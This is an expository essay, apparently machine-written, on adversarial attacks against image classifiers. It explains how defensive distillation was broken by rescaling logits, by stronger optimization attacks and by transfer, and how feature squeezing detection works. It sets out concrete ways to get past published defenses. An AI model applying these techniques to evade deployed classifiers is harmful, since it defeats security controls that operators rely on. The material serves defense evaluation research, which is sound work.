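# Defensive Distillation and Feature-Space Defenses: How to Judge a Defense That Raises the Cost of Attack Without Removing It

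## Adversarial inputs and partial defenses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make a program report a dog where it had reported a cat. Such attacks predate modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists demonstrations from 2004 against spam filters, and credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

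Researchers have proposed many defenses since, and other researchers have broken many of them. Two well-known examples are defensive distillation, which retrains a network, and feature-space defenses, which work on the features a network takes in or computes. Both did well against the attacks that existed when they came out, but much worse against attackers who studied the defense first. Some defenses of this kind still leave the attacker with more work than before, and the label "broken" doesn't show how much more.

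### How a classifier decides

A classifier takes an input and assigns it one class from a fixed list. Most experiments on adversarial examples use three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The network receives each image as a list of numbers from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), with one number per grey pixel and three per coloured pixel.

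The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 for cat, dog and ship into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the classifier picks the most probable class, cat. The softmax never changes the order of the classes, so an attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to close the gap of 2 between the cat and dog logits.

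Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. The gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to each parameter, which shows which way to adjust that parameter. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

### The search for the smallest change

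Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the problem in the form that one of the two groups of 2013 gave it. Take an image $x$ and a wrong class $t$, and look for the nearest image $x'$ that the classifier $C$ puts in that class:

$$\text{minimize } \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } C(x') = t \text{ and } x' \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel at a legal brightness. As it stands the problem is hard to solve, partly because the assigned class jumps from one value to another and offers no slope to follow. So the attacker swaps the hard condition for a penalty and minimizes

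$$c \cdot \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_t(x')$$

where the second term falls as the network comes to favour class $t$. The constant $c$ sets how much closeness counts against success. The attacker solves the problem again and again with different values of $c$, and keeps the successful image with the least distortion.

The fast gradient sign method needs much less computation because it takes only one step. It moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever lowers the loss for the target class. Carlini and Wagner point out that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest change. A defense that withstands it may therefore still fail against a stronger attack.

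One explanation for why tiny changes can fool a network is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so small effects add up. Suppose the cat picture is now a grey image of 784 pixels, and changing any one pixel by 0.01 moves the gap between the cat and dog logits by only 0.001. To close a gap of 2 by changing one pixel, the attacker would have to change it by 20, which is impossible because pixel values only run from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes all 784 pixels, each in the harmful direction, a change of about 0.026 per pixel is enough. That is between six and seven steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. This calculation ignores pixels that are already fully black or white, and real networks are not this simple, but it gives a fair idea of why images with thousands of pixels are so easy to attack.

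The attack above is targeted, since the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should output. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success. A single success rate for targeted attacks may not show how much the difficulty varies with the target class. Turning a 4 into a 9 is presumably easier than turning it into a 0, so Carlini and Wagner report the easiest target, the hardest and the average separately.

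"Nearest" also needs a measure of distance, and the literature mostly uses three. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker changes three pixels of a grey image by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the L0 distance is 3, the L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3, and the L∞ distance is 0.2. If the attacker instead changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01, the L0 distance is 784, the L2 distance is 0.28, and the L∞ distance is 0.01. The two changes are about the same size under L2, but the first is twenty times as large under L∞. A defense can therefore look strong under one norm and weak under another, even when both evaluations are correct.

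All three norms are proxies for whether a person would see the same thing in both images, which nobody can compute. The definition in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) requires that the model's answer change, the human annotator's answer stay the same, and the two images lie close together in the human's own feature space. In practice, researchers measure changes in pixels. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats resistance to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which seems right. A sticker on a road sign changes some pixels by a large amount and deceives no driver, yet NIST cites an attack of this kind that fooled a road-sign classifier.

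Researchers can report an attack's results by measuring the distortion it needs to succeed. Alternatively, they can fix a limit on distortion, such as an L∞ distance of 8/255, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach their goal within that limit. Robust accuracy, the corresponding measure for a defense, is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack within the same limit.

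### What the attacker sees and knows

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and so compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

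Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another, so hiding a model's parameters protects it less than one might expect. An attacker can train a substitute on a black-box model's answers, use full access to the substitute to craft adversarial examples, and send them to the original model. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access from the start for this reason. NIST's reason for assuming it is that white-box tests measure how a system performs in the worst case.

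An attacker can know the model without knowing the defense. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes static attackers, who use existing methods without tailoring them to any defense, from adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design the attack around it. A static attacker may still know every parameter of the classifier. Suppose the defender adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. A static attacker looks only for an image that fools the classifier, so the detector may reject it. An adaptive attacker adds the detector's score to the quantity being minimized and searches for an image that gets past both. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks, which is tidy but hides the case that makes a defense look strongest, where the attacker has full access to the model but doesn't know the defense is there.

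### Upper and lower bounds

The distance $r$ from an image to its nearest adversarial example is usually unknown for networks of practical size, but researchers can bound it from above and below. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.28 shows that $r$ is at most 0.28, and a better attack may lower this upper bound on robustness. A proof that no adversarial example lies within distance 0.05 shows that $r$ is at least 0.05. No future attack can invalidate this lower bound, provided the proof is sound and the attacker keeps to the norm it covers.

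When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Robust accuracy measured on a test set is therefore only an upper bound. If a model has 60% robust accuracy under some attack, the true figure is 60% or less, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where this one failed.

A proof would settle whether a defense works, but the two main routes NIST names both have drawbacks. Randomized smoothing, which bases the prediction on how the model behaves when noise is added to the input, reduces accuracy. Formal verification, which checks the network's output mathematically, requires heavy computation. Many defenses have no proven lower bound on robustness, and the case for them is that no known attack works.

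A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works, largely because of gradient masking. Most attacks on images follow the gradient, and a defense can flatten or scramble the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The attack then fails and the defense appears to work. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) describes a recent case. The defense combined a network's intermediate representations at several noisy image resolutions. Part of its appeal was that the changes attacks made to an image resembled the target class, as one would hope of a model that sees somewhat as people do. Zhang and colleagues found severe gradient masking, which they traced to the randomness and the ensembling. Using standard adaptive techniques, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100,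 within an L∞ limit of 8/255.

Attack evaluations can also contain mistakes. An attack gives an upper bound on a defense's robustness only if its alterations stay within the limits set for that defense. Because of a bug, an earlier version of the same evaluation used alterations ten times larger than allowed, and its results had to be corrected.

Failed attacks are still evidence, but their value depends on the effort and skill behind them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticizes assessments that use mismatched models, unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets. AutoAttack, a standard package of four complementary attacks that needs no manual tuning, partly addresses these problems. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable lost much of their measured robustness when AutoAttack's creators ran it on them.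 But AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every model, so its robustness figures are also upper bounds, and a defense with an unusual mechanism still needs an attack designed for it.

### Robust image classification in 2025 and 2026

The models that have held up best come from adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack, within an L∞ limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, with a limit half as large, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%. In both cases the attack turns roughly one correct answer in five into an error. The defense also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The best undefended models reach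 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, though part of that gap reflects differences in design and training data. Robustness is improving slowly. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10, against 71.07% for the leading model it used as a comparison, and the newest model in Bunzel's leaderboard data dates from 2024. Rando and colleagues call even this restricted problem "largely unsolved to this day".

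Robustness of this kind does not give a classifier human-like vision either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the images built to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched a person's choice about half the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time.

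### The two defenses, and what is left to ask

Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier copy of the network produced, instead of right-or-wrong labels. In its first tests, it cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

Feature-space defenses act on either the features of the input or those a network computes in its hidden layers. Feature squeezing, for example, reduces the number of colours in the input or smooths it. Other defenses check the hidden-layer features for signs of tampering or change them to make attacks harder.

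If robustness means that no adversarial example exists within some limit, one successful attack within that limit shows that the defense has failed for that image. This is the right standard for a claim to have removed the weakness, but it is of little use for judging a partial defense, which makes attacks harder, rarer or slower without preventing them all. Locks and passwords are also partial defenses, and people judge them by how much they hinder an intruder. A defense for a classifier might force the attacker to make a larger and more visible alteration, use more computing time, or spend weeks of expert work. It also matters whether the attacker can do this work once and then reuse or share the method, or must repeat it for every target. Judging a defense that can be beaten therefore means working out how useful it still is, and against which attackers.

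## Defensive distillation and how it was defeated

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. Engineers train a large network, use it to label the training images with probabilities, and then train a smaller network on those labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned the method into a defense by giving the second network the same design as the first. They wanted to use the extra information in the probabilities. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the first network may give it a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, whereas the ordinary label is just 7, which pushes the network towards certainty. They expected a network trained on the probabilities to fit individual images less tightly, so that its output would change less when someone altered an image slightly.

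### The four steps

The method uses a version of the softmax with an extra number $T$, the temperature, which divides the logits:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. At $T = 100$, the logits of 5, 3 and 1 from the earlier example give cat, dog and ship almost equal probabilities of 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327.

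Defensive distillation then goes as follows:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run this network on the training images, still at temperature $T$, and record the probabilities it gives each image. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

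The defense needs only one extra round of training and doesn't slow the finished network down. In tests by Papernot and colleagues, it changed accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. They acknowledge that a perfectly trained second network would reproduce the first one's probabilities, but they argue that real training never achieves this and that in practice the second network resists attack better.

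### Why a high temperature should help

The mathematical argument concerns the Jacobian, which is the table of slopes of every output probability with respect to every pixel. In the notation above, the slope of class $i$'s probability with respect to pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\, F_i \Big( s_i - \sum_l F_l\, s_l \Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the slope of class $i$'s logit with respect to the same pixel.

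Papernot and colleagues conclude that, if the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature $T$ shrinks all these slopes, both through the factor $1/T$ and because $T$ divides the logits inside the exponentials. An attacker who follows the slopes would then have to change the image more.

This is true only when $T$ is large compared with the gaps between the logits. With two classes, cat and dog, the formula reduces to $\frac{1}{T} F_{cat} F_{dog}$ times the slope of the gap between their logits. For a gap of 5, that multiplier is 0.0066 at $T = 1$, rises to about 0.045 near $T = 3$, then falls to 0.0025 at $T = 100$.

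The fourth step is a more serious problem. The network runs at a high temperature only during training, and attackers target it at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that changing the temperature doesn't change the network's weights, so any smoothness it learned in training should remain. They didn't prove this and said it needed further formal analysis. Their argument also holds the logits fixed, although training can change them.

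### The results of 2015

Papernot and colleagues tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which several of them had helped devise. The attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. It ranks pixels by how much changing them would favor the target class, sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value, and repeats until the classification switches or it has changed 112 input values. They took 100 test images from each collection and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

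On MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% without distillation to 24.67% at $T = 5$, 1.34% at $T = 20$ and 0.45% at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 67%, 18.23% and 5.11% at the same temperatures. Distillation at $T = 1$ left the rate at 91% on MNIST, so most of the protection against this attack came from the higher temperature, and retraining on soft labels did little by itself.

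Papernot and colleagues also measured the slopes. The average slope was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 of them with distillation at $T = 100$. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, and reported that distillation reduced the slopes by a factor of more than $10^{30}$. But they ran their computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and can't represent anything smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so slopes that small may just be rounding errors.

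A third measurement has a similar weakness. On MNIST, the average share of pixels that the attack changed rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, which the paper counted as a large gain in robustness. But the attack stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image. The average therefore seems to reflect mostly this limit, and is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might work better, and named the fast gradient sign method among those still to test. They were more confident about attackers who knew of the defense, writing that defensive distillation would not start an arms race because it wasn't clear how an attacker could use that knowledge.

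### What happens when the temperature returns to 1

Training rewards the network for giving the right class a high probability. At $T = 100$ the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network can only do this by making its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They added up the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

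Suppose an ordinary network, given a picture of a cat, outputs a cat logit 5 above the dog logit. With only these two classes, the probability of dog is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067. A network in training at $T = 100$ needs a gap of 500 to produce the same probability, since $500/100 = 5$. When the temperature returns to 1, the gap is no longer divided by 100, and the probability of dog becomes $e^{-500}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-218}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

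The slope then becomes zero as well, because it is the product of the cat probability, the dog probability and the slope of the gap, and the dog probability is now zero. An attack that uses this slope to find which pixels would make "dog" more likely gets zero for every pixel, so it has no indication of how to change the image, even if an adversarial example is very close.

The attacker can get around this by dividing the logits by 100 before applying the softmax, which returns the gap to 5 and the dog probability to 0.0067. The division adds a factor of 1/100 to the slope, but the gap in the distilled network changes 100 times as fast with each pixel, so the two cancel and the attacker recovers the ordinary network's slope. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one.

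In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-x}$ rounds to zero once $x$ passes about 104. A gap of 5 grows to 100 at $T = 20$, which is roughly where the success rate on MNIST levelled off in 2015. The 5 is only an example, so the match proves nothing. But rounding would explain why the attack collapsed at about that temperature and why raising it further made little difference.

### The first break

Distillation stops the two versions of the saliency map attack for different reasons. One version computes slopes from the final probabilities, and on distilled networks these slopes vanish as described above. Papernot's team told Carlini and Wagner that it had used this version against distilled networks. The original version computes slopes from the logits, so nothing rounds to zero, but it treats a change in any logit as equally important. Raising the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 makes no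 practical difference to the probabilities, whereas lowering the leading logit from 10 to 0 can change the answer. The attack may therefore pass over a useful pixel because that pixel also raises the logit of a class that has no chance of winning. This seldom matters on an ordinary network, but distillation magnifies all the logits and the irrelevant changes along with them.

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to the attack. They divided the logits by $T$ and took slopes from the resulting probabilities, simplified the rule for ranking pixels, and searched over single pixels instead of pairs, which cut the computation in each step by a factor of several hundred. On MNIST at $T = 100$, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels, just under 5% of the image. Papernot and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.45% at the same setting.

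The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner conclude only that distillation gave no extra security. They warn against inferring from these results that it made the network easier to attack, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. More broadly, they criticize the defenders for seeing an attack fail and not finding out why. The original attack had failed for a superficial reason, which a small change was enough to get round.

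### Three stronger attacks, and a break by transfer

The repaired attack was still a greedy search that made no claim to find the smallest change. In their second paper of 2016, Carlini and Wagner built attacks designed to do that, one for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The L2 attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

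where $t$ is the target class and the logits are those of $x'$. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term measures how far the target class trails the leading class, and reaches zero when it catches up. The formula uses the logits directly, so no softmax can round the slopes away. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, then $f$ is 100 times larger too, and the attack's usual search over values of $c$ finds a smaller one to match.

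They chose this $f$ after comparing seven candidates on ordinary networks. Attacks using the best candidates needed about a third of the distortion that the worst required. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier work had mostly recommended, performed poorly, so defenses at the time seemed strong partly because attackers were minimizing the wrong quantity.

The other two attacks build on the same idea. For L0, the attacker runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, fixes it at its original value, and runs the attack again on the remaining pixels. The attacker repeats this until the attack fails, then keeps the last set of pixels that worked. For L∞, the attacker penalizes every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fit under it. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

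All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks distilled at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each of them. The old saliency map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, just as it had in 2015. With the new L2 attack, the average distortion needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

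They also broke the defense without using the distilled network's slopes. In the formula above, $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead for the attack to succeed. A high $\kappa$ therefore produces images that the network misclassifies with great confidence, and these transfer better to other networks. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, nearly all of the images transferred once $\kappa$ reached about 20. From an ordinary network to a distilled one, the same result required a $\kappa$ of 40. Distillation did make transfer harder, but an attacker could overcome that by raising $\kappa$.

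Papernot and other colleagues reached a similar result in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They crafted adversarial examples on a substitute model and used them to evade a distilled network. They explained that distillation protects a network against infinitesimal changes to the input, but attackers make finite changes. They classed defenses with this flaw as gradient masking.

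### The distortion that distillation still adds

A 100% success rate leaves out how much the attacker had to change. The second paper by Carlini and Wagner gives the average distortion for ordinary and distilled networks, with the target class chosen at random:

| Norm | Images | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
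| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner describe the L0 and L2 attacks as slightly less effective on distilled networks and the L∞ attack as about equal. That is fair for MNIST but understates the difference on CIFAR-10, where distortion increases by around 80% in two of the three norms. The hardest target classes show the same pattern, with the L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.51 to 0.92. The one exception is the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, where the L∞ distortion falls from 0.0092 to 0.002, but this fits the other figures so badly that it may be a misprint.

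The extra distortion is hard to see. An L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six brightness steps, compared with a little over three for the ordinary network. Both are within the eight-step limit that researchers now usually set for CIFAR-10, so the average attack on either network would count as a success under that limit.

It isn't clear that distillation caused the increase. Two networks of the same design can differ in robustness because their training started from different random values, and the table gives no spread across training runs. The temperature experiment seems to be evidence against a real effect, since distortion should rise with temperature if distillation caused the increase. But that experiment compared distilled networks only with one another, so it can't rule out a benefit from retraining on soft labels that is the same at every temperature. It also used MNIST, where the difference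 was already small.

The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) is a useful check because it uses only the network's final answer and needs no slopes. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those after which the answer is still wrong. Brendel and colleagues report that distillation raised the median squared distortion from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. In ordinary L2 distance, that is about 8% more on MNIST and 52% more on CIFAR-10. The increase on CIFAR-10 is therefore unlikely to come from some remaining difficulty with slopes. However, Brendel and colleagues say that they used the same networks as Carlini and Wagner. If that means the same trained copies and not only the same design, we can't tell from their result whether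 another pair of networks would show the gap.

Some evidence also comes from estimates of how near an adversarial example could possibly be. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a simple bound. If the cat logit leads the dog logit by some gap, and the gap can't shrink faster than a certain slope anywhere near the image, then the attacker has to move at least the gap divided by that slope. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the gap and the slope by 100, so distillation can't improve the bound just by enlarging the logits. The paper reports higher estimates of this bound for distilled networks. But it estimates the steepest slope from a sample of points near the image, and if the sample misses a steep spot, the estimated bound comes out too high. The estimate therefore proves nothing about any particular network.

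Another oddity suggests that distillation does more than enlarge a network's logits. If that were its only effect, dividing the logits by $T$ would restore every attack that works on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method still did badly after the division, and said they couldn't explain it. This gives an attacker little trouble, because stronger attacks work.

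The evidence makes a modest real gain on CIFAR-10 plausible, but gives little reason to believe in one on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 gain may come from reduced overfitting. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Carlini and Wagner's tests got 98% of its training images right but only 80% of new ones, and soft labels may have reduced that kind of overfitting, as Papernot and colleagues had hoped. If so, other ways of preventing overfitting might work equally well. Someone could test whether the gain is real by training a dozen networks with distillation and a dozen without, then comparing the two groups under the same attack.

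### The defenders' replies

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report dated 19 July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested one of the attacks left untested in 2015. They ran the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at $T = 100$. They don't mention Carlini and Wagner's modified attack or try dividing the logits by $T$. Their result shows that distillation stops a second attack when the attacker doesn't adjust for it, which doesn't answer the objection.

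Members of the original team gave a fuller answer in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They accept that attackers can now evade the defense, and that it destroys slopes that some attacks need without reducing the model's errors. Their new version changes the loss for the second network and, as *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes it, keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. This removes the change of temperature between training and use that inflated the logits. They tested the new version with adversarial examples crafted on both undefended and defended substitute networks, and found it less prone to gradient masking and to transfer than the original. This is a much narrower claim than the one made in 2015.

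The same tutorial cites an experiment on text-processing networks in which distillation made little or no difference to robustness. Attacks on text differ from attacks on images because words can only be changed in discrete steps, so this result doesn't bear directly on the gain on CIFAR-10, but it is evidence against distillation as a general defense.

### The same effect in 2025

In their 2025 survey, Chattopadhyay and colleagues still repeat the original figures for the drop in attack success and the reduction in the slopes, and they call the improvement remarkable.

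Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) rediscovered the effect, apparently by accident, in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*. They trained image classifiers at various temperatures and tested them at temperature 1. They used ordinary labels and no second network, so their experiment isolates the temperature from the rest of distillation. They don't cite Papernot and colleagues, and present the gain in robustness as a new discovery.

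Their main test was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small steps along the slope and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, a network trained at temperature 1 got none of the attacked images right. Robust accuracy was 0.56% at a training temperature of 10, 91.09% at 30 and 94.29% at 100. The last figure is less than one percentage point below the network's accuracy on unaltered images and far above the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard. It would be very surprising if changing one number in the training loss had made the network that robust.

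Xuan and colleagues say that their tests reflect the network's true sensitivity because they generated the attacks at temperature 1 and so didn't weaken the slopes. But by Carlini and Wagner's account, temperature 1 is where the slopes of such a network vanish. Xuan and colleagues do notice that the slopes are small, and they attribute the robustness partly to that and partly to the network keeping all the wrong classes at about the same distance, which leaves an untargeted attack with no clear direction. Both may contribute. Running PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would help to separate the two effects, but Xuan and colleagues ran every attack at temperature 1.

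Xuan and colleagues' other results suggest masking. Under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, robust accuracy at a training temperature of 100 was 37.32%, not 94.29%. Even 37.32% is probably too high. The same attack left an ordinary network with 19.19% robust accuracy, although PGD had reduced it to zero, so the attack can't have been running at full strength. Xuan and colleagues also state that their networks don't resist targeted attacks. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can try a targeted attack towards each wrong class until one works.

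## Feature squeezing and the dispute over its strength

Unlike defensive distillation, which retrains the network, feature squeezing changes only the input image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing* that a digital image holds more detail than anyone needs to recognize its contents. A grey pixel can take 256 values, yet people read a handwritten digit just as easily in pure black and white. An attacker can hide changes in the surplus detail. If the defender discards that detail, the network should give the same answer as before for an ordinary image, but an adversarial image may lose the changes that made it work. A large difference between the network's outputs for the original and squeezed images therefore suggests tampering.

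### How the detector works

Xu and colleagues use two kinds of squeezing. The simpler kind reduces colour depth by rounding every pixel value to one of a few levels. To keep $b$ bits, the program multiplies the value by $2^b - 1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by the same factor. Five bits give 32 levels, about 0.032 apart. Values of 0.51 and 0.52 both become 0.516, so a change from one to the other disappears. However, 0.53 becomes 0.516 and 0.54 becomes 0.548, so rounding can also enlarge a small change that crosses a cutoff.

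The other kind of squeezing is smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes a lone white pixel on a black background. Non-local means, a slower filter, averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

Rounding works best against attacks that change many pixels slightly, while smoothing works best against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. On MNIST, rounding to one bit raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, but left it at 0% on images from their L0 attack. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter raised accuracy on the L0 images from 0% to at least 85%.

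The detector combines the squeezers as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image as it arrived and record the probabilities.
2. Make one squeezed copy of the image with each squeezer, and run the classifier on every copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of the original. This sum is the L1 distance, which runs from 0 (identical predictions) to 2 (complete certainty about two different classes).
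4. Take the largest of these distances as the image's score.
5. Reject the image if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, return the answer for the unsqueezed image.

With $s_1, s_2, \dots$ for the squeezers, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \| F(x) - F(s_k(x)) \|_1$$

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat, and the classifier gives cat, dog and ship probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. After the pixel values are rounded, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, a distance of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10 from the original prediction. After the image is smoothed, they are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, a distance of 0.80 + 0.79 + 0.01 = 1.60. The score is the larger distance, 1.60, so smoothing exposes an altered image that rounding alone would have missed.

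Xu and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary images exceed it, which requires no adversarial examples. The thresholds were 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet. They differ so much because squeezing hardly affects digits but damages photographs. The two-by-two median filter lowers accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, and many of those images therefore get high scores.

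Xu and colleagues point out that a defender who squeezes every image and trusts the result can be fooled. If the classifier receives only the one-bit version, an attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, while the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the original and squeezed versions exposes the attack.

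### Results against attackers who ignore the detector

Xu and colleagues first tested the defense against static attackers, who had full access to the classifier but did not account for the squeezing. They used up to eleven attacks on 100 images from each dataset. The best combination of squeezers for each dataset detected 98.15% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. The false-positive rates on held-out ordinary images were 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33%, respectively.

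A false-positive rate of 5% is high for most uses. If ten images in 10,000 are adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector will catch eight or nine of them and also reject about 490 legitimate ones. Xu and colleagues used lower false-positive rates when they compared their detector with a competing one. Detection of successful attacks fell to 78.75% on MNIST, at a false-positive rate of 0.40%, and to 61.88% on CIFAR-10, at a rate of 1.28%.

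Even at the higher rate, the detector missed many images from two older attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which repeats the same step in small increments. It caught 20.8% and 55% of their successful images, respectively, on CIFAR-10, and 43.4% and 64.4% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes than the newer ones, and that the squeezers are better suited to small changes. That may explain the result for the fast gradient sign method, but it doesn't fit the iterative method, whose average distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.008 in L∞ and 0.368 in L2. Both figures are below those for Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, which the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

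An attack's goal may matter more than its size. On both colour-image datasets, the three untargeted attacks had the lowest detection rates. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer can push an image towards a class it already resembles, and squeezing may then fail to return it to the correct class.

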